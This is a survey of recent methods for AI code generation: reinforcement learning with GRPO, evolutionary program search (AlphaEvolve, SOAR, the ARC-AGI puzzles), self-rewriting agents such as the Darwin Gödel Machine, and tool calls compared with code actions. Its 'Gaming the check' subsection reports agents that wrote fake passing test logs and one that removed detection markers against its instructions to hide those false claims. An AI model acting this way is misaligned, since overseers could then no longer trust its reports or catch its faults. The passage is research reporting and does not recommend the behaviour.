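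A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, each attempt gets an advantage A, its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight programs pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The passing programs get an advantage of 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one and minimises

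−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a passing program by more than 20% brings no further benefit in that update. Every token in a program shares the same advantage, so a good line in a failed program becomes less likely along with the bug.

If all eight programs for a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Partial credit is one remedy. *RefineRL* (2026) compares three rewards for a program that passes some tests before its first failure. A program that passes 8 of 10 gets 0 under an all-or-nothing rule, 0.8 under a linear rule and 0.64 under a squared rule, which makes later tests worth more. Training also depends on the quality of the tests, since weak ones can reward programs that don't do the task. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis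 and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a training set with about 100 tests per problem, many so similar that they limited what the model could learn.

### A detailed example from ByteDance

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, used this method on Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 contest problems, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Their training problems are not public. They evaluated the model on 456 hard problems from AetherCode, a collection drawn from major contests.

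As training went on, the model reasoned for longer before answering, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. With this training alone, accuracy levelled off at about 33%. Zhang and colleagues then added an earlier stage in which the model learned to judge whether a program was correct, using 160,000 programs that tests had already labelled. This raised the plateau to about 38% at a similar length. They also replaced the hard limit of 90,000 tokens with a reward for correct answers that declines gradually from 60,000 tokens, and accuracy then rose faster with length.

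Training on longer answers soon took too much computing time. At 100,000 tokens, one step took about four hours on 256 graphics processors. So the researchers trained the model to work in rounds of writing a program, judging it, and rewriting it using one of the criticisms. The model could also run up to 16 such threads in parallel and submit the program it rated highest.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
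|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several separate attempts, best-rated one submitted | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread with repeated rewriting | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread with repeated rewriting | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads of up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

Here, rewriting beat fresh sampling for the same amount of computation. This is compatible with Verma's result, partly because the model is far larger and was specially trained to find faults. Verma also counted fresh attempts as a success if any of them passed the tests, whereas this system had to choose one program without running the tests. In a separate experiment with eight fresh programs per problem, its choices solved 48% of the problems, while perfect choices would have solved 54%.

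Training the whole loop together, rather than writing and judging separately, made little difference at the largest budget (61% against 60%) and lowered the single-attempt score by about 4 points. The full system beat GPT-5, which solved 46%, but used about 127 times as many tokens as one of its own single attempts.

### Does training add abilities or make them more reliable?

Researchers broadly agree that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but they disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems that the starting model could not have solved even with many attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines this capability expansion as solving at least one problem on which the starting model would fail however many samples it drew. Nobody can test that directly, and unlimited sampling would eventually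 produce almost any program, because a language model gives nearly every program some tiny probability. In practice, the dispute is about pass@k for large values of k, such as 256 or 1,024.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known case for doubting that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Trained models did better with few samples, but the starting models often caught up or overtook them with many. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the starting model could solve and gained only 5.4%. One reason to expect such a limit is that, with an all-or-nothing reward, training has nothing to reinforce on a problem where every attempt fails.

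Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from code. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 256 samples per problem, their model solved about 73% of the AetherCode problems after training with rewards for programs that passed tests, compared with 57% to 59% before. They suggest that contest programming leaves more room for new strategies than mathematics does. However, their baselines were versions that had already been trained to imitate worked solutions, not the original model, and this imitation may have narrowed the range of programs the model tried.

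*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made little progress on synthetic programming tasks for a long time and then abruptly began to solve them. The paper takes this as a sign that models can discover new procedures during training. But a tiny success rate that grows in proportion to itself would also look flat for a long time before rising sharply, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't show whether the models discovered anything new.

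Training can also make a model able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during training. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell despite the gains.

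In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers pass@1,024 depends on the task and the training data. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. On a puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, however, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of contest programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics with code moved pass@1,024 in opposite directions.

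The trained model used fewer methods per problem than the starting model, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same problem. On one programming problem, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen answers is a small sample, though. A method that the starting model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases.

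So far, the evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning helps models solve more problems within a realistic number of attempts, at least on some hard coding tasks. It does not show that the trained models can solve problems the starting model could never solve with unlimited attempts. Still, for someone who can make only ten attempts, a rise in the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two is as useful as a new ability. The starting model also matters a lot. In *TailSFT* (2026), models that had kept a wider range of solutions during earlier training did worse than conventionally trained models on their first attempt at Python problems, but better after reinforcement learning.

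## Evolutionary search over programs, including a system's own code

Evolutionary search combines sampling, which writes every program from scratch, with self-repair, which usually takes one program through a few corrections. It keeps a population of programs, most of them flawed, and repeatedly uses a language model to change the more promising ones. Researchers have used it to find mathematical constructions and to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. Since 2025, some have also applied it to agents' own code.

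### The basic loop

Evolutionary search over programs is older than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza helped establish in the early 1990s, software changes programs at random, swaps parts between them and keeps those that score best. But random changes to ordinary code usually break it, so the method needs a huge number of attempts. A language model can propose changes that a programmer might make, such as replacing a slow loop with a faster one.

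*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, as having two main components. A generator, which is a language model, varies the programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically writes, scores them. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks one or more parents from the population, favouring those with high scores.
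3. The language model reads the parents' code and writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system adds the program to the population if it is good enough or different enough, then returns to step 2.

If the system kept only the highest scorers, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately, so one idea can't spread through the whole population at once. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by traits such as length and complexity, and keeps the highest-scoring program in each cell. The system can then keep a 20-line program that scores 60 alongside a 200-line program that scores 75, and the shorter one may be easier to improve.

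### What the evaluator has to measure

The evaluator has to give partial credit. If every early program scores zero, the system has no basis for choosing which ones to build on, just as reinforcement learning gets no signal when every attempt fails. The evaluator also has to use little enough compute to run many times, and its score has to reflect what the user wants.

If the charity employee scores programs on 1,000 names she has already corrected by hand, a program that stores those 1,000 answers in a table gets a perfect score but fails on next month's list. She could catch this by keeping 200 of the names out of the search and testing the winning program on them.

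Other loopholes are harder to notice. Suppose the task is to fit circles into a square without overlaps, and the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of the square's width to allow for rounding errors. The search can improve its score by making every circle slightly too large. Among thousands of variations, some will exploit this loophole by accident, and the system will select them as parents.

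Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that a discovery in mathematics needs either a proof of correctness that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it. Even with a reliable check, setting up a good search can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints of their problems and the scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

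### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first well-known system of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which *Nature* published in January 2024. FunSearch evolved one short function inside an otherwise fixed program.

One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. FunSearch's function gave every point a priority, and the fixed part of the program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. A short program can check every point in such a set, so verifying the result doesn't require trusting the language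 model.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) evolves larger pieces of code. Its best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. The *AlphaEvolve* paper reports a method that needs 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, along with improvements to 13 other matrix multiplication algorithms.

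The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because each method can treat the blocks of a large matrix as single entries. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the usual method takes about 1,074 million multiplications, Strassen's about 282 million and the new one about 255 million. That is 10% fewer than Strassen's, but software doesn't run 10% faster, because adding numbers and moving data also take time.

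According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started from a minimal skeleton and evolved an optimisation procedure, which then searched for the 48-multiplication algorithm. This took 15 mutations, which changed the procedure's starting values and its loss function (the quantity it tries to minimise), among other things. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing the sums with the definition of matrix multiplication. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell how much the settings had to be adjusted for each of AlphaEvolve's published results.

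Other groups have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, using models anyone can download. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget. The second comparison is fairer because the first uses AlphaEvolve's published scores rather than new runs.

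### Lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians also want to know how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. They write ω for the smallest exponent such that multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n<sup>ω</sup> operations. The usual method shows that ω is at most 3, and Strassen's shows that it is at most 2.81. It can't be below 2, because the result has n<sup>2</sup> entries.

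In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They built on a technique that turns the search for a bound into an optimisation problem, in which any numbers that satisfy the constraints prove an upper bound on ω. Earlier researchers had solved a version with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem to run in parallel on graphics processors, which let them solve a version with nearly 7 million.

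That step alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then modified the optimisation program, which increased the total improvement to 0.000162, so this second step contributed about 40% of the gain. Some of that 40% may come from accumulated optimisation rather than better code, because each new program started from the best solution its parent had found. Each evaluation took about five hours on one graphics processor.

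To rule out rounding errors, Dupont and colleagues converted the final solution to exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the unfavourable direction. They expected this approach to yield further modest gains, but thought larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas.

OpenAI soon claimed a much larger one. In October 2026, it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, including one with an upper bound of 2.25. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model worked mostly from a single prompt per problem and averaged three hours of computing per solution found. By that account, the model reached the result by reasoning its way to a proof, without a population of programs.

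On 24 November, OpenAI published a further preprint claiming that 2.25 is also the lower limit, which would make ω exactly 2.25. The preprint's argument, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, is that any circuit for the task needs at least n<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. Root.cz (2026) reports a second claim from the same day, a faster Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in about n·√(log n) steps instead of about n·log n. For a million data points, that would be about 4.5 times fewer steps if the hidden constants are equal, which they may well not be.

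Neither claim is settled. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* notes that independent mathematicians have not validated the matrix paper, and that OpenAI describes the collection as raw research output that may contain problems. OpenAI supplied a machine-checked proof of the lower limit, but it covers only circuits without division, and the paper claims more than that. OpenAI also withdrew three of the October manuscripts, because of a sign error according to Xataka. None of this affects the speed of existing software. Strassen's method can save time on large matrices, but the much smaller bounds that came later, including the claimed 2.25, haven't led to a faster algorithm in practice.

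### SOAR: training the model on its own search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs but leave the language model unchanged. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) present SOAR, which also trains the model on the programs it wrote during the search. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the coloured-grid puzzles, with five models that anyone can download. For each puzzle, SOAR looks for a Python function that turns the input grids into the output grids.

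For each puzzle, the model first writes 3,000 programs. It then makes 3,000 refinements, each time seeing a program and what that program got right and wrong on the examples. The system has to choose which program to refine next, and if it always picked the best one, it could use up its refinements on a program that can't get any better.

SOAR uses Thompson sampling, a standard method, to choose which program to refine. It draws a random number for each program and refines the one with the highest number. Programs that solve more of the examples tend to get higher numbers, but SOAR sometimes picks others, and a bonus encourages further exploration. Every refined program joins the pool and can itself be refined.

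SOAR then runs all 6,000 programs on the test input and chooses the answer by vote, weighting each program's vote by the share of examples it got right. If two programs fit every example and produce grid A, while seven programs each fit a third of the examples and produce grid B, grid A gets 2 points and grid B gets 2.33. Many poor programs can therefore outvote a few good ones. The benchmark reduces the harm by allowing two answers per puzzle, so here SOAR would submit both grids.

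#### Learning from failed programs

Most of the 6,000 programs are wrong, and for many puzzles all of them are. SOAR can still train on a wrong program by pairing it with a new puzzle that it is certain to solve. Suppose a puzzle requires flipping a grid from left to right, but the program flips it from top to bottom. SOAR runs the program on the puzzle's inputs and records its outputs as the correct ones, which creates a new puzzle about flipping from top to bottom. This method, called hindsight relabelling, gave 2.4 million training examples from the 400 training puzzles. Pourcel and colleagues kept at most 50 per puzzle to save computing time.

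The selection mattered a lot. They tested several options on the 14-billion-parameter model by measuring how many training puzzles it solved with 3,000 samples:

| Training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only, without relabelling | 34.7% |
| Relabelled programs, chosen at random | 32.4% |
| Relabelled programs, the most accurate ones | 34.3% |
| Relabelled programs, half the most accurate and half the least accurate | 36.5% |

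Relabelling beat ordinary training on correct programs only with the last selection, and by less than two points. So most of the gain in this test came from training on the model's own attempts, and relabelling added a little more.

SOAR also trains the model to refine programs, using cases where a refinement turned a wrong program into a correct one. One model trained on both skills did better than two models each trained on one. With 3,000 samples, the combined model solved 39.8% of the training puzzles, compared with 36.5% for the model trained only on writing programs.

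#### Results

Pourcel and colleagues repeated the cycle of search and training four times on the training puzzles. They then ran two more rounds on the 400 public test puzzles without using the answers. In those rounds, SOAR chose programs by how well they fitted the examples, then relabelled them as before.

| Model | One attempt | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples and 3,000 refinements | After training | After two test-time rounds |
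|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

Given the same number of attempts, refinement beat plain sampling for every model, unlike in several of the self-repair studies. One likely reason is that SOAR could choose what to refine from thousands of programs, whereas those studies repaired every failure or only the latest one. The comparison is by attempts rather than tokens, though, and refinement prompts are longer.

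Search alone raised the models' scores from 1–2.5% to 14–26%. Pourcel and colleagues report that four rounds of training added another 10 to 19 points, though the table shows 14 to 19. The trained models in the table learned from the attempts of all five models. When each model trained only on its own attempts from one earlier round, the gains were much smaller, and the smallest model reached 19.9% instead of 33.0%. The pooled data also came from more rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, but it suggests that the small models learned a good deal from programs the larger ones had found.

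The best result came from combining the votes of all five models, a total of 30,000 programs per puzzle, which solved 52% of the puzzles. At least one of the programs gave the right answer for 57.25% of the puzzles, so better voting could add only about five percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger reasoning model, solved 38.25% with a single program per puzzle.

Without training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Training raised that ceiling, but each round helped less than the one before. On puzzles SOAR had solved, its programs became more alike with each round. On unsolved puzzles, variety fell after the first round and then levelled off, which Pourcel and colleagues attribute to the relabelled failures.

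### Evolving plain instructions, and evolving without the model

Jeremy Berman used evolutionary search on the same puzzles without training a model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists his first system, which evolved Python programs, at 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. ARC Prize runs this test itself on a semi-private set of puzzles, so the score isn't directly comparable with SOAR's 52% on public puzzles.

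For the harder ARC-AGI-2, Berman switched to evolving instructions in plain English. A computer can't run these directly, so a language model follows them on the example grids, and the system scores the resulting grids. An instruction like "extend each arrow until it hits a wall" takes a few words, while the equivalent Python has to define what counts as an arrow. But the model may follow the same instruction differently from one run to the next, so the score is less reliable than a program's.

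Berman's system scored 29.4% on the semi-private set in September 2025, at a cost of $3,648. Eric Pang's system, which evolves a growing library of Python programs, had scored 26.0% two weeks earlier for $476. These scores are only weak evidence that English works better than code, because Berman's system cost nearly eight times as much and the two differed in other ways.

*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026), by contrast, uses the language model only at the start. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, is given the puzzle and generates programs in a language with 41 operations. A genetic algorithm then evolves two populations, or islands, of 4,000 programs each. Each island starts with 40% of its programs from the model and the rest generated at random.

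Every program in this language has up to 20 steps, and each step has an operation and five arguments. Every combination is valid, so changing or swapping steps never causes a crash. That lets the system test about 1.6 million programs per puzzle in at most ten minutes, but the language can't express many rules that Python can. A program's score is the share of grid cells it gets right on the examples.

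A new program copies each of its 20 steps at random from one of its two parents. With Dyachenko's mutation settings, only about four values change per generation across all 8,000 programs, so the search mostly looks for a better combination of existing steps, many of which the language model wrote.

Of 60 puzzles, the model's own suggestions solved two, and the genetic algorithm solved four more. Three other programs fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The score can also be misleading during the search, because in many puzzles most of the grid doesn't change, so a program can score well by copying the input. In one run that started from random programs, the best program got 93.5% of the cells right without fitting the examples.

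Six solved puzzles are too few for firm conclusions. Dyachenko had used 20 of the 60 puzzles during development, and he says his tests without the language model were incomplete because their settings changed along the way. The puzzles he lists as solved also appear to come from ARC-AGI-1 rather than from the harder ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set he names. ARC-AGI-2 reuses ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as training material. If the solved puzzles did come from there, his 10% isn't comparable with other scores on ARC-AGI-2.

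### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit code can also edit its own harness. Doing so changes how the agent uses its model but not the model's weights, whereas SOAR changes the weights and keeps the search procedure fixed. People can read a harness change line by line, undo it, or try it with another model. They can't read a weight change this way because it is spread over billions of numbers.

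The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of that name. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Real agents cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding benchmarks instead.

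The search starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. It looks at tasks the parent failed and proposes an improvement, which the parent then makes by editing its own code. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it goes into the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, so a low-scoring agent can have a high-scoring descendant several generations later.

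After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed the same, but the agents gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to write several solutions and choose between them. Some of the gains carried over when the researchers put other models into the improved harness.

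The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the archive, each agent built only on the latest one, and the system made little progress. When the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, scores rose but ended lower than the full system's. So agents that were better at coding also seem to have been somewhat better at improving agents.

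The final scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of many agents using the same tasks that had guided the search. But a 30-point rise is far too large to be luck alone. The starting agent was also very basic, which left plenty of room for improvements that human developers had already found for their own agents.

#### Gaming the check

One experiment showed how such a system can exploit its evaluator. Some agents had claimed to run tests they had not run, and had written fake logs in which the tests passed. The researchers scored agents on this problem, using special markers in the logs to detect invented tool use, and had the system try to improve the score. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the evaluator could no longer detect the false claims that remained.

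The researchers noticed the trick because they kept a record of every change and could read the edited code. A fixed evaluator that the agent couldn't edit would have prevented it, but even then an agent can find programs that score well for the wrong reasons, like the one that stores the 1,000 corrected names.

#### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, but an agent that codes well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang et al., 2025) instead judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. It reports better results in less computing time than earlier self-improving agents.

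The procedure that picks parents and generates changes is usually fixed too. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the improvements into one program, and allows changes to both. This is meant to help with tasks other than programming. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing code, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, for example.

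Two more systems from 2026 played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. In Continual Harness, one component studies the agent's play and rewrites the agent's instructions, memory, skills and helper agents. ARC Prize lists it at 20.5% on the public games. A-Evolve, an evolved group of agents with nine skills drawn from competition logs, scored 12.3%. A coding agent that searched its game logs and wrote Python scripts to analyse them scored 50.2%. The teams reported these scores themselves, and the agents may have used different models, so the gap doesn't show that rewriting the harness lowered scores. But the results provide no evidence that self-modification beats a simple hand-written harness.

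## Calling ready-made functions compared with writing code

A harness also determines what form a model's actions take. It can offer the model ready-made functions to request one at a time, or let the model write and run a program. Both designs can use the same functions, but they differ in how often the model has to run and how much data it has to read.

### A tool call and a code action, step by step

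A tool call works like this:

1. The harness puts a description of each available function in the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request, such as {"name": "get_invoices", "input": {"customer_id": 17}}.
3. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation, including the new result, and either writes another request or answers the user.

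With a code action, the model writes a script instead:

1. The harness shows the model which functions a script may call, often as "stubs" that give each function's name and arguments but not its inner workings.
2. The model writes the script, and the harness runs it in a sandbox.
3. Whenever the script calls one of the functions, the harness runs that function and passes the result to the script, not to the model.
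4. When the script ends, the harness adds its printed output or error message to the conversation.
5. The model reads that output and either writes another script or answers the user.

Many agents get their functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A company can write one MCP server for its accounting system, and any agent that supports the standard can then use it. This made it easy to connect an agent to hundreds of functions, but their descriptions take up space in the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a setup with five servers and 58 functions, whose descriptions use about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything.

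### Adding up the overdue invoices of 200 customers

Suppose a company has 200 customers with ten invoices each, and its accountant asks an agent for the total amount overdue. The accounting system has one function that lists the customers and another that returns one customer's invoices. If each invoice takes 40 tokens, all 2,000 invoices take 80,000 tokens.

If the model makes one tool call at a time, it takes 202 steps to request the customer list, request each customer's invoices, and give its answer. The model's input at each step is the whole conversation so far, so the first customer's invoices are in the input 200 times. Over the whole task, the model processes about 8 million tokens of invoice data, although providers usually charge less for cached text. The model then has to pick out the overdue invoices and add them up without running code.

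Many models can also make several requests in one step. That could reduce the number of steps to three, but the model would still have to read all the invoices and add them up.

With a code action, the model could write this:

```python
today = "2026-11-30"
total = 0
for customer in list_customers():
    for invoice in get_invoices(customer["id"]):
        if not invoice["paid"] and invoice["due"] < today:
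            total += invoice["amount"]
print(total)
```

| | One tool call at a time | All invoice requests in one step | One script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model steps | 202 | 3 | 2 |
| Different invoices the model reads | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Invoice tokens in the model's input, counting repeats | about 8 million | 80,000 | 0 |
| Function calls to the accounting system | 201 | 201 | 201 |

The script has weaknesses too. The model has to use the correct field names, "paid", "due" and "amount", before it has seen an invoice. It also receives only what the script prints. If some invoices are in dollars or have a note that the customer disputes them, a model that reads every invoice might detect this, but this script will add them to the total. A careful agent would print a few invoices first, which takes one more step.

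If a programmer had foreseen the accountant's question, a ready-made function for the overdue total would have answered it with a single call.

### What code adds and what it still depends on

The invoice script uses a loop, a condition and a variable that holds the running total. Variables also let a script move data without the model copying it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of attaching a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. With tool calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again as an argument, which can take an extra 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting and may introduce mistakes.

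A script can also check for a message every minute without running the model each time. It can define new functions, such as one that calculates how many days late an invoice is, and the agent can save them as skills.

Code written by an agent can only use the interfaces and permissions available to it. If the agent's account can read invoices but not change them, a script can't mark one as paid. Nor can it check whether a payment has arrived if the sandbox has no connection to the bank. The accounting system may also limit the number of requests per minute, and a loop can reach that limit much faster than a model making one call at a time.

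### When one of the tools runs any program

A code action is often itself a tool call. In Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling*, the model sends a structured request to a tool named "code_execution", with the script as its argument. So the important difference between calling ready-made functions and writing code is how much an argument can express.

The function get_invoices accepts only a customer number. A database function that accepts SQL, the standard language for databases, is more flexible because each query is a small program, and one query could return the overdue total. A tool that runs any Python script, with access to files and the internet, accepts almost any program. With this tool, an agent can write its own version of a missing function or use other software on the computer, so only its sandbox and permissions limit what it can do, not the list of ready-made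 functions.

Coding agents often work this way. In November 2025, the developer Simon Willison wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and code libraries more effective. *Code execution with MCP* (Willison, 2025) presents Anthropic's proposal as a way to bring the two approaches closer together.

### CodeAct and the first large comparison

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, introduced CodeAct, a design in which every action an agent takes in its environment is a piece of Python code. They tested 17 language models, comparing code with requests in JSON (the structured format shown above) and requests in a fixed text format. On tasks that needed only one function call, where loops and variables couldn't help, most models did at least as well with code as with the other formats. Wang and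 colleagues suggest this is because models see so much code in training.

They also wrote 82 harder tasks, such as planning a trip, which usually needed several calls to several functions. Each model had up to ten turns, and only an exactly correct answer counted. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, including two ties. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average.

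These results are less clear for weaker models. No open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and one of the two ties was at zero. Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%). All 17 models are now old, so the study is better evidence of why developers became interested in code actions than of how much code actions help today.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's best-known figure is a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%. In that example, the functions are files that the agent can browse, so it reads only the descriptions it needs. But an agent can also read descriptions selectively without writing code. In another Anthropic example, a search tool reduced the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700, and the model could still make ordinary tool calls.

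In late November 2025, Anthropic released programmatic tool calling, which lets a script call a developer's functions. In its example, which resembles the invoice task, a script finds which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget without the model reading the more than 2,000 expense items. Anthropic reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark for AI assistants. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, though the savings are far more modest than 98.7%.

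Anthropic's later documentation also includes a test where the feature didn't help. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Each turn needs only one or two sequential calls, so a script has little to combine. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic reports about 38% fewer billed input tokens and no change in accuracy.

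### Independent comparisons from 2026

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark for function calling. Eleven models did as well or better when they called functions by writing code instead of JSON, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points. But the average over all 14 was lower with code (77.0% against 78.6%), because three OpenAI models did 20 to 27 points worse. These three often wrote the characters "\n" where a script needed a real line break, which made the script invalid Python. Without them, the average is 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

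Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models are better at code actions, but GPT-5.4-mini had the line-break problem in March 2026 and the older GPT-5-nano did not. Their functions only returned the arguments, so the benchmark tested whether models could write correct calls, not whether they could use the results.

The same study tested how models handle many calls at once. Using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the necessary calls for up to 70 items, but succeeded on only 75% of tasks with 72 items and none with 100. Using code, it succeeded on every task at both sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such problem with JSON, so the limit seems to be specific to some models. Code used more tokens than JSON for tasks with fewer than about 26 calls, and fewer tokens for tasks with more calls.

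In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026), an independent researcher, used functions that return data. He built a simulated company with 42 functions for things like billing, customer records and calendars. He fixed his main tests and analysis before running three open models on 119 tasks. He later repeated the code condition with stubs that didn't describe what the functions return.

| Model | Success with tool calls | Success with code, return values not described | Success with code, return values described | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, code with descriptions |
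|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with tool calls. As in the invoice example, they had to guess the field names before seeing any data. With the descriptions, all three models did better with code, although Gemma's gain was within the noise.

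Some of the token savings came from searching for functions rather than loading all 42 descriptions. To isolate the effect of writing code, Rai also had a small model first select a few functions for each task. Qwen then used 15,099 tokens per task with tool calls and 5,703 with scripts, so writing code saved many tokens by itself. But the tasks came from only 21 templates and the simulated functions responded instantly, so the results may not carry over to real companies.

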